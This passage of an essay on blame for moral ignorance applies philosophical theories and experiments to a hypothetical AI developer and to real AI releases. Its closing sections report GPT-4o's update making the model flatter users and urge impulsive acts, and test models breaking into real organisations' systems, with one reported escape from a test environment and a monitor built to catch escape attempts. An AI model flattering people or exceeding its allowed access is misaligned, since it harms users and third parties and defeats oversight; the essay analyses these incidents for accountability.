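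Gunnar Björnsson's position lies between Calhoun's and Moody-Adams's. In *Explaining (away) the epistemic condition on moral responsibility* (2017), he notes that people appeal to what someone "should have known" without making the standard clear. As we saw with the slaveholder, he thinks blame depends partly on how hard it was to care as one should. Suppose another developer is just as unconcerned as Mara, but works at a company where every launch meeting begins with a question about customers' mail. She has to keep ignoring a question that Mara never hears. Björnsson could say that the other developer is more to blame without saying that Mara is innocent.

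### Vices that a whole trade can share

Mason and Wilson (2017), in *Vice, Blameworthiness and Cultural Ignorance*, side mostly with Moody-Adams, but they don't think ignorance has to be chosen to be blameworthy. They start from Rosen's example of an American father in 1952 who pays for his sons' education but not his daughters'. He may love his daughters and want only good things for them, so the decision need not in itself show ill will. But if a vice led him to believe that girls need less education, or kept him believing it, Mason and Wilson think his ignorance is blameworthy, even if he never did anything he thought was wrong.

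Mason and Wilson hold that a virtue requires a motive that lasts, is strong enough to lead to action, and doesn't easily give way to other motives. Someone has a moral-epistemic vice if she cares too little both about the truth and about other people's welfare or fair treatment. They think this usually happens because a stronger desire overrides these concerns, such as the desire to see oneself as infallible, in arrogance, or to keep comfortable beliefs, in what they call laziness. For example, people tend to attribute crimes to the criminal's nature and not to his circumstances, and Mason and Wilson point out that this belief is convenient for anyone who benefits from an unequal society.

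They also count an excessive desire to agree with one's peers as a kind of laziness. They cite Stanley Milgram's experiments as evidence, but admit that these are controversial. Milgram's subjects obeyed instructions to give what they believed were powerful electric shocks to a suffering person, but obeyed far less often when other participants, secretly working with Milgram, refused. If developers are similar, one colleague who insists on asking about customers' letters may change what the rest of the team is willing to release.

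Mason and Wilson reject the defence that everyone else was doing the same. Even if we don't "expect" people to do better, in the sense of predicting that they will, we may still be entitled to demand it of them, so a large majority can be to blame.

The defence that the truth was too hard to see is more serious. Miranda Fricker uses it for Herbert Greenleaf, a film character who dismisses what a woman tells him, as men of his time routinely did. She thinks he is responsible but not blameworthy, because it would have taken an exceptional person to do better. Mason and Wilson reply that we need to know what made the truth hard to see. If it was the person's own vice, that vice is what we blame him for. And if some people in the same culture did see the truth, they may have cared more about it.

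They may also have been luckier. A developer might worry about leaks because her last employer had one, or because her sister is a privacy lawyer. To show that Mara's ignorance came from vice, an investigator would need to compare her with developers who had seen roughly the same evidence. Mason and Wilson argue that widespread ignorance is blameworthy when a vice causes or sustains it, but they don't claim to have settled particular cases.

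Their most useful point for Mara is that she may have a moral reason to look for more evidence, even if everything she has heard supports the belief that leaks are not a developer's concern and gives her no reason to look further. In their example, a business owner who wants only to make money has no need to find out where her palm oil comes from, but one who wants to act morally ought to learn what palm oil does to orang-utans. Mara could therefore be to blame for hearing so little, even if her belief was a fair conclusion from what she had heard.

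### What developers say about their responsibilities

Researchers have mostly studied the culture of AI work by interviewing developers. *The Ethical Agency of AI Developers* draws on semi-structured interviews with 40 developers about the ethics of the job. Tricia Griffin interviewed more than 40 for her doctorate and describes them in Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*. She found that they compartmentalise but realise they face moral choices. Many felt they lacked the tools or support to choose well, and she recalls one who tried to balance fairness against safety without understanding the trade-off. At conferences, she says, developers examine each other's models for technical faults, but there is no prestige in examining the models' ethics. In interviews about "ethical wisdom", developers were also largely aware of their dilemmas but had little consistent training or guidance,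 in an industry that rewarded profit and prestige.

Another group of researchers interviewed 40 developers of predictive software for American health care. Of these, 70% made remarks that showed moral engagement, but most of the remarks showed only awareness of a moral issue. Fewer went further, for instance by recognising a personal responsibility or an opportunity to act. The researchers also found eight ways developers played down possible harms or avoided personal responsibility for preventing them.

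*Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* is based on interviews with 27 AI engineers in industry, open-source projects and universities. They build systems from ready-made modules that many people have worked on. Guidelines on responsible AI include questions about how a system might do harm, and these engineers often thought that answering them was outside their "agency, capability, or responsibility". These are three separate claims, since an engineer may have no power over a decision, may not know how to assess a risk, or may think the risk is not hers to assess.

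Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, reanalysed interviews with 27 AI professionals, 13 in technical jobs and the rest working on legal or social questions. The researchers sorted what people said by the conditions that can make it impossible to hold anyone accountable. Twenty passages described practitioners who had no contact with existing standards for their work, a problem that none of the 15 papers the researchers reviewed had raised. Responsibility spread across teams came up in more than 20 passages, as did responsibility spread across companies. One engineer compared AI developers to an aircraft maker that blames its supplier, and imagined them saying "I am just using someone else's component." Only four passages presented AI as inevitable or too complex to control, compared with 27 in the papers. The excuse that nobody can control AI may therefore be more prominent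 in scholarship about the industry than among people who work in it. But Nguyen and colleagues warn that their counts show how well the interviews support a theme, not how common it is.

*Excuses, excuses* (2025) combines existing studies of developers with philosophical work on the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. It concludes that developers see themselves as responsible for more than their role, but lack a community that would examine their choices. It treats this as a failing of the marketplace, which has allowed developers to be unthinking about their responsibilities.

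These studies give little support to the idea that AI developers in general are unable to see moral questions in their work, since most of those interviewed saw some. Developers may still be unable to see a particular danger or judge how serious it is. The best-supported explanation for why developers leave moral questions unasked is that they think someone else should ask them, which also fits what some of the IBM developers said about whose job certain risks were.

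The studies are much worse at detecting unwillingness to look. People seldom tell an interviewer that they would rather not know, and those who agree to talk about ethics may be more conscientious than their colleagues. The developers also mostly described their work in general, not why they failed to ask a particular question before a particular release. An investigator can't infer from these studies why Mara didn't ask.

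### Three explanations of Mara's silence

Suppose Mara was unable to see that her customers' letters were her concern. Volitionists excuse her, since she never chose to avoid the question while thinking she ought to face it. Capacitarians excuse her too, because she lacked the ability or a fair opportunity to notice. Arpaly would probably treat her like the boy from the isolated community, provided she hadn't ignored evidence. Harman would still blame her if she knew that the letters might leak, because she would have cared too little about a harm she knew of.

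Mara's inability is unlikely to have been complete, however. Benson's slave would have had to rethink his whole society, whereas Mara already knows that letters to a doctor are private and would be furious if a postman gave hers to someone else. She only has to apply that belief to software. Her training may have kept her from making this connection, much as Benson thinks culture affects people's judgment in some areas and not in others. But the connection is simple, and capacitarians would need good evidence that she couldn't make it.

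Now suppose she was unwilling to look because the answer might have delayed the launch. Quality-of-will theorists can blame her because her reluctance shows how little she cared about the customers, and capacitarians can blame her because it didn't deprive her of the ability or the opportunity to ask. Volitionists need more, since a person can choose not to know without believing that the choice is wrong. Even affected ignorance, as Moody-Adams describes it, therefore doesn't automatically pass their test.

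Some cases come close to passing the volitionist test. *You Oughta Know* is about people who avoid information because they realise that it would move them to do what morality requires. Mara would be one of them if she put down the article on leaks to protect her plans. But many people whose ignorance suits them never make such a choice. According to *Knowing Better*, ignorance can be motivated even if the person has never considered the matter, and it can still be culpable if she benefits from it while others bear the harm and the facts are easy to know. This account fits Mara well if she has never had a reason to take up an unwelcome question. Volitionists would reject its conclusion about blame.

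Finally, suppose Mara thought that someone else was supposed to protect the letters. This is the closest to what developers tell researchers, and they may be right if another team has taken on the job. But if every team assumes that another one tests for leaks, nobody runs the test, even though each team may have an understandable reason for its assumption.

Mara doesn't have four other teams to rely on. She alone decides when to release the assistant, and if she had asked herself who else was checking it, she would have realised within a minute that no one was. Volitionists still excuse her if the question never occurred to her. Capacitarians can blame her for not asking it, unless her trade's habits made even that question hard to think of. Quality-of-will theorists would ask whether she would have released the assistant even if she had known the risk, as they would in the case where a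 contractor falsely assured her that it checked for leaks. If she would have, she is like Aquinas's hunter.

Botting (2015), in *Inabilities, Excuses and Exemptions*, agrees with Moody-Adams that inability generally doesn't excuse, but not because the ignorance is affected. He thinks people have responsibilities because they belong to certain kinds of group and take part in what the group does. If AI developers are such a group, Mara shares responsibility for how they handle private mail, even if she never saw a problem. This may explain why she owes her customers an apology and some help. It is less clear that it makes her deserve resentment, since someone can inherit a debt without being to blame for it.

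### Dissenters and published warnings

In version 4, nobody in Mara's trade raises the question. Real developers can rarely say this of their whole industry. Many of the IBM developers, for example, brought up leaks in their interviews. A developer today is more likely to be able to say that nobody on her team raised the question.

Dissenters show that the culture didn't make the truth impossible to see, but not that every member had a fair chance to see it. A paper that Mara has never come across shows that the danger was discoverable, but a colleague who raises it at lunch gives her a reason to think about it that day. How people treat a dissenter also matters. If Mara's colleagues laugh at him, she has heard the warning, but people she trusts have also taught her not to take it seriously. Björnsson could say this makes it harder for her to care, while Mason and Wilson might see it as an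 opportunity for the vice of conformity.

A warning that reaches a developer matters to volitionists only if she thinks she ought to follow it up and decides not to. For capacitarians, it makes the danger easier for her to notice and makes it fairer to expect her to notice it. Quality-of-will theorists learn most from how she responds. A few critics do less to undermine Calhoun's excuse, because it depends on the absence of *widespread* criticism. Feminists had criticised many of the practices Calhoun discusses, and she still thinks ordinary people who took part in them could be blameless. The excuse weakens as criticism spreads, so an investigator has to ask how familiar developers were with it on the release date.

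Fear of the consequences is a different excuse. Griffin says that developers who object to what a company asks of them can resign, do the job badly on purpose, claim that it isn't feasible, or become whistleblowers, which often means giving up their careers. Someone who keeps quiet for fear of losing her career may deserve sympathy and less blame, but she is not ignorant. That fear also doesn't explain why a developer never tested her own assistant when she could have done so in private, on invented mailboxes.

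## Whom ordinary people blame for not knowing

Philosophers test these theories partly by asking whether they fit our verdicts on particular cases. Sher, for example, objects that volitionism excuses Alessandra, who forgot the dog in the van. These verdicts usually come from philosophers, many of whom have a theory to defend, but researchers have also put cases like these to people who have no such theory.

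### Moral ignorance

Susan Wolf thought we would intuitively deny that JoJo, whose dictator father raised him to be cruel, is responsible for his cruelty. David Faraci and David Shoemaker tested this in 2010. On a scale from 1 ("not at all blameworthy") to 7 ("completely"), participants rated JoJo's blameworthiness at about 5 on average, and they blamed his father more. JoJo's average did not change significantly in a version of the story where he learned about other moral views and rejected them.

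In *Huck vs. JoJo*, Faraci and Shoemaker (2014) then tested a case with a less extreme upbringing. They gave 168 people one of two stories about Tom, a white man who believes he has a moral duty to humiliate people who aren't white. Tom sees a black man who has fallen in the street and spits on him. In one story, Tom grew up in New Orleans, learned to respect everyone equally, and decided as an adult to become a racist. In the other, he grew up on an isolated island where people taught him racism, and he embraced it. The average blame rating was 6.68 for the Tom from New Orleans and 5.40 for the Tom from the island.

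Another 168 people read stories in which Tom goes against his beliefs and helps the man up, much as Huck protects Jim. They praised the islander Tom more (5.40) than the Tom from New Orleans (4.28). Shoemaker reported in a piece for Oxford University Press (2015) that he and Faraci had looked into this several times with the same results. Their explanation is that an upbringing like the islander's makes it harder to see what is right, so people blame him less for missing it and give him more credit for seeing it.

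These verdicts count against Rosen's view, which would excuse the islander altogether unless he had knowingly done something wrong earlier. They fit best with Björnsson's view that blame depends partly on how hard it was to care as one should. But both Toms sincerely believe they are doing their duty, so Faraci and Shoemaker compared two ways of becoming morally ignorant, not an ignorant man with one who knew better. Volitionists could say that the Tom from New Orleans probably ignored his conscience at some point. Spitting on someone is also very different from thinking, as Mara does in version 4, that leaks are not a developer's concern.

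### Forgetting

Samuel Murray, who defends the vigilance-based capacitarian account, has also run experiments on lapses. In *Responsibility for Forgetting*, he and his colleagues asked online participants about Randy, who promises his wife that he will buy ingredients for a friend's birthday cake. A phone call distracts him and he drives past the shop. The researchers varied how much Randy cared about the errand and how stressful the call was. In the second study, he learned either that he was losing his job or that he probably wouldn't get a promotion that would have paid for a holiday. In the third, he forgot to submit a travel form for a conference after hearing either that his father was in hospital or that his brother couldn't use a football ticket.

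The table gives the share of the variation in blame ratings that each factor accounted for, leaving out what the other factors explained.

| Study | Participants | Stress | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 281 | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 399 | 15.2% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 387 | 36.0% | 0.3% (not significant) |

Participants blamed Randy less when he was under more stress, but on average they still held him somewhat responsible. Concern had small effects, usually smaller than those of stress, but in the first study it affected ratings of fault and guilt slightly more. Murray and his co-authors had predicted that concern would make no difference. They accept that their data don't confirm this, but they still think it is likely.

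The researchers count the results as evidence for capacitarianism, because stress makes it harder for people to use their abilities. However, how much each factor matters depends on how sharply the stories vary it, and they vary stress sharply, from a spare football ticket to a father in hospital. The researchers deliberately chose errands that Randy had no duty to care about. Quality-of-will theorists blame people for caring too little about what matters morally, so they needn't expect people to blame Randy much more for being indifferent to a cake. They do have to explain why participants blamed him even when he cared about the errand.

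Stanley and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Forgetting and blame*, found in seven experiments with 6,181 participants that people who attributed a failure to forgetting generally got more blame, because participants thought they could and should have prevented it. Forgetting reduced blame only when it seemed hard to prevent, as when the person had tried to remember or had a cognitive impairment.

Neither set of experiments is about a person who, like Mara, never thought of a danger in the first place.

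### Why people punish thoughtlessness

In *Mental control and attributions of blame for negligent wrongdoing*, Samuel Murray, with Krasich and other colleagues, proposes that people who blame someone for negligence are judging her mental control, the degree to which she guides her thoughts and attention over time. The researchers ran four experiments with 841 participants. In the first, people read about a parent who forgets ice cream in a hot car or leaves one of three children behind in a shopping trolley. The more control participants thought the parent had, the more they blamed him, and the link seemed to depend on how easily they could imagine him being more careful. In two further experiments the team varied how much control the person seemed to have, and blame varied with it.

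In *One thought too few* (2024), Arunima Sarin and Fiery Cushman discuss three common explanations of why we punish negligence: we react to the bad outcome, we infer that the person has a bad character, or we blame her for an earlier decision not to take care. Quality-of-will theorists look for something close to the second, and volitionists for something close to the third. Sarin and Cushman think all three explanations cover many cases but miss something. In a 2022 draft of the paper, they argued that people also hold others directly responsible for failing to bring to mind information that would have helped them avoid a serious risk.

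Sarin and Cushman, in *Why do we punish negligent behaviors?*, reported that participants punished negligent people whether or not harm occurred. Participants also punished someone who was negligent and did no harm more than someone who was careful and caused harm. Their explanation is that punishment serves to change how people think and act in future.

This resembles the capacitarian verdict, but it may not support the capacitarian theory. If people punish thoughtlessness because punishment makes others more thoughtful, the practice could be useful even if the thoughtless person doesn't deserve it. A volitionist could accept all of Sarin and Cushman's account and still hold that people who are punished for thoughtlessness are sometimes blameless.

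### When an AI system does the harm

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five online experiments with British and American participants. Each involved hacked bank accounts, and participants rated each party's causal role, foresight and blame from 0 to 100. In the second experiment, a user either told an AI system to break into the accounts or just asked it to make money quickly, in which case the system chose hacking by itself. Participants blamed the user more than the system when he had ordered the break-in (87 to 47), but blamed the system more when he had only asked for money (74 to 50). It made no significant difference whether the system also chose the goal.

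The fourth experiment, with 159 participants, added a developer. Some participants read that the developer's tests had shown the system could suggest ways to attack banks, but the developer released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. The others read that the developer had not tested the system enough, and that experts thought proper tests could have anticipated the failure. Blame ratings averaged 78 for the developer who knew and 82 for the one who hadn't tested enough, which was not a significant difference. Participants rated the developer who knew higher on foresight, at 81 compared with 62.

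Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed a developer who didn't find out about a danger as much as one who knew about it, but the two stories also differed in other ways. The developer who knew had a criminal for a user, while the other developer's user made an innocent request and went grocery shopping. The criminal may have drawn some of the blame away from the developer who knew. Participants do seem to shift blame between people, since adding the careless developer to the story about the innocent request reduced Brown's blame from 50 to 36.

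The experiment was also too small to show that people blame the two developers equally. Given the spread of the ratings, the average rating for the developer who hadn't tested could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 points lower to 13 points higher than the other's.

Participants also weren't told why the tests were insufficient. They may have imagined someone who skipped them with a guilty conscience, as Mara does in version 1, or someone who was overloaded, as in version 3. They may even have imagined a company rather than a person, which is how Carro and Lagnado describe the role. The three theories disagree about these missing details. A better test would present all five versions of Mara and keep everything else the same.

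Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, varied what the agent knew more cleanly, though the agent was not a developer. Their 513 participants read about Jarvis, who spreads a fertiliser that pollutes groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot, and either knew about the pollution or did not. The season was either dry, and many people became ill, or so rainy that nobody did. Jarvis's knowledge accounted for about 19% of the variation in how wrong participants thought his action was, and the outcome accounted for less than 2%. Whether Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot made no overall difference.

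So people do treat ignorance as relevant when nothing in the story suggests the person should have known. But these figures are for judgments of wrongness, and people can judge an act wrong without blaming the person as much.

### Whether bad outcomes mislead us

In 2017, Levy and Talbert each proposed an error theory, an explanation of why people mistakenly judge that someone like Alessandra deserves blame for a mere lapse. On their account, when we hear that the dog has collapsed, the bad outcome leads us to read into Alessandra's forgetting an indifference she never felt. We then blame her for the indifference but believe we are blaming her for the lapse. If that is right, her case gives capacitarians no support. Levy and Talbert have different views of blame, but both need such an explanation because on both views a caring person who simply forgets has an excuse.

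There is good evidence that outcomes influence people's reactions. Cushman, Anna Dreber and others studied how people punish and reward those who cause accidents, and found that the outcome mattered more than the person's intent, according to Harvard Gazette's *What really matters* (2009). Cushman suggested that people should notice this habit and ask whether focusing on intent would be fairer.

Knowing the outcome can also make a risk look more obvious than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a little-known historical conflict and estimate how likely each of several endings had been. Those told that a particular ending had happened rated it more likely than those who weren't told, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know. This is a reason to be careful with Carro and Lagnado's foresight ratings, since all their participants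 already knew about the hacking.

People may also overlook excuses. In *Situational Dependence and Blame's Arrow*, Isserow gives the examples of a looming deadline, trouble at home and a heated phone call, which can partly excuse people but which she thinks we are rather bad at detecting in others. The experiments on Randy suggest that people do make allowances when they are told about the pressure. In ordinary life nobody tells them, so a customer whose letters have gone astray is unlikely to know how overloaded Mara was in version 3.

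Other evidence counts against the error theories. Sarin and Cushman's participants punished negligence that harmed nobody, so harm is not the only reason people blame the negligent. Randy's lapses also did little damage, as they only left his friend without a cake.

The second study about Randy raises a more specific problem for the claim that we read indifference into lapses. Participants rated how much he cared about getting the ingredients. When the story said that he cared a lot, they gave him almost 6 out of 7, even though they knew he had forgotten. Most of them evidently didn't think his forgetting showed indifference, yet on average they still held him somewhat responsible. Irving, Murray and colleagues suggest in *The Catch-22 Of Forgetfulness* that people blame the forgetful more because they see forgetfulness as a character flaw, but less because they think forgetful people have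 less control over their own minds. If so, the flaw people see is forgetfulness itself, not the indifference that Talbert suspects.

Levy and Talbert could reply that a missing cake is too minor to distort anyone's judgment and that the effect appears when a house burns down. That may be true, but it is difficult to check because many experiments on accidents don't say how careful the person was. Nobes et al. (2023) point out that most researchers in this area vary intention and outcome but not negligence. For example, in a story that *They Should Have Known Better* takes from earlier research, Cynthia drives through a large pile of leaves because her little brother asks her to, and kills two children hiding inside. People who blame Cynthia may be reacting to the deaths, or they may think that nobody should drive into something without knowing what is in it, even if it turns out to be empty.

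Bad outcomes probably increase the blame that people assign for lapses, but they don't fully explain it. Hindsight can especially distort judgments about whether a developer could have thought of a risk, because a failure looks easier to imagine after it has happened.

### Whether the theory should answer to the verdicts

Philosophers disagree about how much ordinary people's judgments should matter to a theory, even when we have reliable information about them. According to a review on Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, Sher uses cases like Alessandra's to show that our "ground-level judgments" conflict with what he calls the searchlight view, on which people are responsible only for what they are aware of. Sher and Clarke think a theory should fit such judgments unless we have a very good reason to give them up. Rosen, Zimmerman and Levy are willing to give many of them up if a sound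 argument requires it.

One argument for correcting the verdicts is that majorities have often been wrong about morality. Most free people in ancient Greece saw nothing wrong with slavery, and a survey of them would not have been evidence that it was permissible. Also, if Sarin and Cushman are right about the purpose of punishing negligence, people would keep punishing it whether or not negligent people deserve it.

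But volitionists can't discard intuitions altogether, because their own argument depends on some. They ask us to agree that a pilot is to blame for taking off with the gust lock on only if she is to blame for not knowing it was on, and that it is unfair to blame people for failing to do what they saw no reason to do. They might say that general principles deserve more trust than reactions to cases, since a principle about fairness doesn't upset us the way a burning house does. However, the principle may convince us only because we are thinking of someone like Anne, who mistook cyanide for sugar. It is less convincing if we think of Mara in version 2.

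The experiments also matter more to theories that claim to explain ordinary judgments. Murray and colleagues say that conflict with those judgments would be a serious problem for both capacitarians and their rivals, because both try to explain how people ordinarily think about responsibility. This is a fair point about quality-of-will theorists, who often appeal to everyday resentment. Such a conflict is less of a problem for Zimmerman, who already says that his conclusion is radical.

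The last experiment on mental control shows how hard it is to settle the dispute by collecting more people's judgments. Some participants recalled times when they had been forgetful, and then judged negligent people less harshly than a control group did. Levy could say that they had remembered how little control anyone has over a lapse, while Sher could say that they went easy on others because they wanted to go easy on themselves. We would need to know what makes someone blameworthy before we could tell which group judged better.

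## The verdicts compared on invented and real cases

Philosophers who accept the rival tests would judge the five versions of Mara's story roughly as follows. Weaker-awareness theorists think a suspicion of wrongdoing, or a belief that wasn't in her mind at the time, is enough for blame. Quality-of-will theorists have two columns because they disagree about whether Mara must know the facts that make her act wrong to be blameworthy. Talbert, and probably Harman, think she must, while Arpaly and Angela Smith do not.

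| Version | Volitionists | Weaker-awareness theorists | Quality of will, knowledge of the facts required | Quality of will, no such knowledge required | Capacitarians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Skips the test, believing this is wrong | Blame her | Blame her | Blame her | Blame her | Blame her |
| 2. Never asks, because she doesn't care | Excuse her unless an earlier choice she knew was wrong left her ignorant | Mostly excuse her, since she suspects nothing | Blame her only if she knew she was releasing it unexamined | Blame her | Blame her |
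| 3. Never asks, because she is overloaded | Excuse her unless she took on the work believing she shouldn't | Blame her if she knew she would overlook things, or if a belief not in mind is enough | Excuse her | Excuse her | Blame her if she could have thought of it and the load wasn't too heavy |
| 4. Thinks such harms aren't her concern, like everyone in her trade | Excuse her unless she avoided a challenge she thought she ought to face | Excuse her, since she suspects nothing | Blame her if she knew the letters might leak | Blame her unless her mistake was honest | Blame her unless her trade's habits made the danger too hard to see |
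| 5. Tests carefully and finds nothing | Excuse her | Excuse her | Excuse her | Excuse her | Excuse her |

A few philosophers would reach different verdicts from those in their column. Levy would excuse Mara even in version 1, Guerrero would probably blame her in version 2, and a capacitarian who accepted Rudy's 2019 conditions would be less ready to blame her in version 3.

Nearly everyone blames Mara in version 1, and everyone excuses her in version 5. They disagree most about version 2. Arpaly, Angela Smith and the capacitarians blame her on the facts given, volitionists excuse her unless they find an earlier choice, and quality-of-will theorists are divided. Even if we agreed on everything Mara thought and felt before the release, we could still disagree about whether she is to blame. In versions 3 and 4, many verdicts depend on a further fact, such as how heavy her workload was or whether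 she knew the letters might leak.

### Judging real releases

Mara is easier to judge than a real developer because we know what she was thinking, and she alone decided to release the assistant. Real cases involve many people, and their companies publish accounts in which "we" decided or "we" missed something. Such accounts seldom describe the mind of a particular person, which is what the tests apply to. Usually we can say only what would have to be true of someone involved before a volitionist or a capacitarian could blame her, and how much of that is public.

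The two cases below are useful partly because the companies published unusually detailed accounts of what went wrong. Critics would have less evidence about a company that published nothing, but that wouldn't show that its staff were less to blame.

### OpenAI's flattering update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In a fuller review on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company says the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please people. Besides flattering them, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI accepts that such behaviour raises concerns about mental health and emotional reliance, but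 it doesn't report harm to any particular person.

OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding answers that score well on several measures. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this change and several others, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so their ratings probably made the model more sycophantic.

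Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's maths, coding, conversation and personality. It ran safety tests, mostly for harm that a malicious user could do, and checked the model's answers on subjects such as suicide and health. Experienced staff talked to the model in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". The company also ran an A/B test, which compared a small number of users' reactions to the new version with reactions to the old one. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the update.

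None of the tests that OpenAI ran before launches tracked sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made this research part of its release process. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's user forum, links to research by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab on people's emotional use of ChatGPT. OpenAI also says that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. So people at the company knew about the general danger, but those who approved the update apparently didn't know that this version had become much more sycophantic.

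They did have a warning of sorts. OpenAI didn't ask its expert testers to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style. But some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The update had good test results, and the company considered whether to hold it back because of these impressions but decided to release it. It now says this was "the wrong call".

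It is hard to tell how strong the warning was. OpenAI doesn't say how many testers had doubts, how firmly they expressed them, or how often testers doubt updates that turn out fine. If testers have doubts every time, a sensible person might discount them. The review was also written after the withdrawal, when hindsight could make vague unease look like a clear signal. But OpenAI says the expert checks were meant to catch what automated tests and A/B tests might miss, so good results on those tests were a poor reason to set aside the testers' doubts. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, called this the biggest miss of the episode.

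The questions nobody pursued look fairly easy to investigate. Someone could have asked the uneasy testers what exactly felt wrong. Someone could also have sent the old and new versions the same messages, including some that described a plainly bad plan, and compared how often each version approved. OpenAI doesn't say how long a proper test would have taken to build, but a rough comparison like this would probably have needed days rather than months. The company mentions no deadline that would have made a short delay a problem. It expected the update to be "fairly subtle", which is also why it gave no advance notice. That may explain why nobody thought further tests were necessary, but it also suggests that users would have lost little by waiting.

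### Who could be to blame for the update

The decision resembles the variant of Mara's story in which she thinks about the test and concludes that launching without it is right. If everyone who approved the update sincerely judged that the users' reactions outweighed the testers' unease, volitionists would excuse them for the launch itself. OpenAI's later judgment that it made "the wrong call" doesn't change this, and the phrase may mean a poor decision rather than a moral wrong. To blame anyone, a volitionist would have to find someone who approved the launch while believing she shouldn't, or someone who had earlier thought that the company ought to test for sycophancy and knowingly left the test out. It isn't publicly known whether anyone did either.

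Weaker-awareness theorists have more evidence to work with, since OpenAI's account makes clear that the people who decided knew about the testers' doubts. But these theorists also need to know how those people understood the doubts. Someone who thought the doubts meant that users might be harmed, and went ahead for the sake of a good launch, knowingly took that risk, unlike someone who thought they meant only that the new style was a little grating. What OpenAI has published is consistent with either possibility.

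For quality-of-will theorists, the record counts partly in OpenAI's favour. Mara in version 2 asks about nothing except the launch, whereas OpenAI's staff checked how the model answered questions about suicide and health. They also withdrew the update within days, although that protected the company's reputation as well as its users. A critic could answer that OpenAI paid more attention to what users enjoyed than to what was good for them. People may like flattery most when it is harming them. OpenAI partly concedes the criticism in its first statement of 29 April, where it says it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It adds in its review that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus.

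The staff's failure to look for sycophancy might show too little concern for users, or it might show that they hadn't realised how people were now using the product, which is a mistake of fact. Talbert could blame a staff member only if that person knew the update might harm users and released it anyway. Arpaly would ask whether the staff would have looked for sycophancy if they had cared more about users' wellbeing. Internal messages from before the launch might help to answer that, but the published account can't.

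Capacitarians have the strongest case. Staff had discussed the danger, the company's rules discouraged it, and testers had sensed that something was wrong, so staff could easily have asked whether the model had become too eager to please. Even Rudy's stricter 2019 conditions may be met, since OpenAI ran expert checks because it knew that its other tests missed things.

However, these facts are about the company as a whole. The staff who had discussed sycophancy may not have been the ones who approved the release, and the researchers on emotional reliance may not have known about the testers' unease. To blame anyone, a capacitarian would have to find a person who had enough of this information, whose job required her to think about it, and who wasn't too overloaded to do so. OpenAI hasn't said whether anyone met these conditions.

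### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

In the second case, the AI company Anthropic was trying to find out how dangerous its own models were. Before it releases a new version of Claude, its family of models, it tests how well the model can break into computer systems. It switches off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the model can do without them. Some of these tests come from Irregular, a company that builds them for several AI developers.

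Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, disclosed that the company's models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during Irregular's tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. In the most serious incident, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of an organisation's live data. The two organisations that Anthropic had contacted by then hadn't noticed anything.

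Anthropic says that neither company knew about the open connection. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began looking for incidents. By the next day it had found the three. It then searched further, and on 9 September it reported a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed because it didn't cover all the relevant records.

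People at Anthropic didn't know that the connection was open, and they didn't know how a model would behave if it found itself on the real internet when its instructions said it wasn't. These two things need separate judgments because one was much easier to find out than the other.

#### The open connection

Seeing why the connection should be checked did not require predicting what a model would do. A model that is good at breaking into systems, has its safeguards removed and is told to attack may hurt someone if it can reach real systems. That general harm was as foreseeable as an explosion in a room with gasoline and an open flame. Anthropic itself says that testing without safeguards is safe only if the test environment is properly contained.

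Before the tests began, someone could easily have checked the isolation by trying to reach an outside website from inside the test environment. Anthropic now expects its outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation. Irregular's chief executive said in November that the isolation controls had not been configured and that his company fixed the problem the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*. Reading the records afterwards was also feasible. Anthropic's July search covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents within two days, though it missed the fourth.

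Anthropic's July disclosure lists several measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, including checking every route to the internet in advance, monitoring the tests as they ran and reading the logs more thoroughly. A month later, Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment itself. It had begun a large effort to strengthen its security in early April, redirecting about 150 product engineers, but it concedes that "what this work missed was evaluations", especially those run by third parties.

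According to the August account, Anthropic built a monitor that blocks a model's action, ends the task and alerts a person if the model tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access. It asked outside testers who work with less restricted models to commit to a set of practices, including telling the model what is off limits. It paused external tests of unreleased models while it made these changes, then resumed them.

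#### What the models did with it

How the models would behave was harder to foresee. Anthropic said in September that it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope, and that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. This part of the case is therefore closer to Mara in version 5. But the company had described milder forms of the same behaviour in earlier reports, such as taking reckless actions to complete a task. A careful reader of those reports would have had reason not to rely on the models' good judgment if the containment failed.

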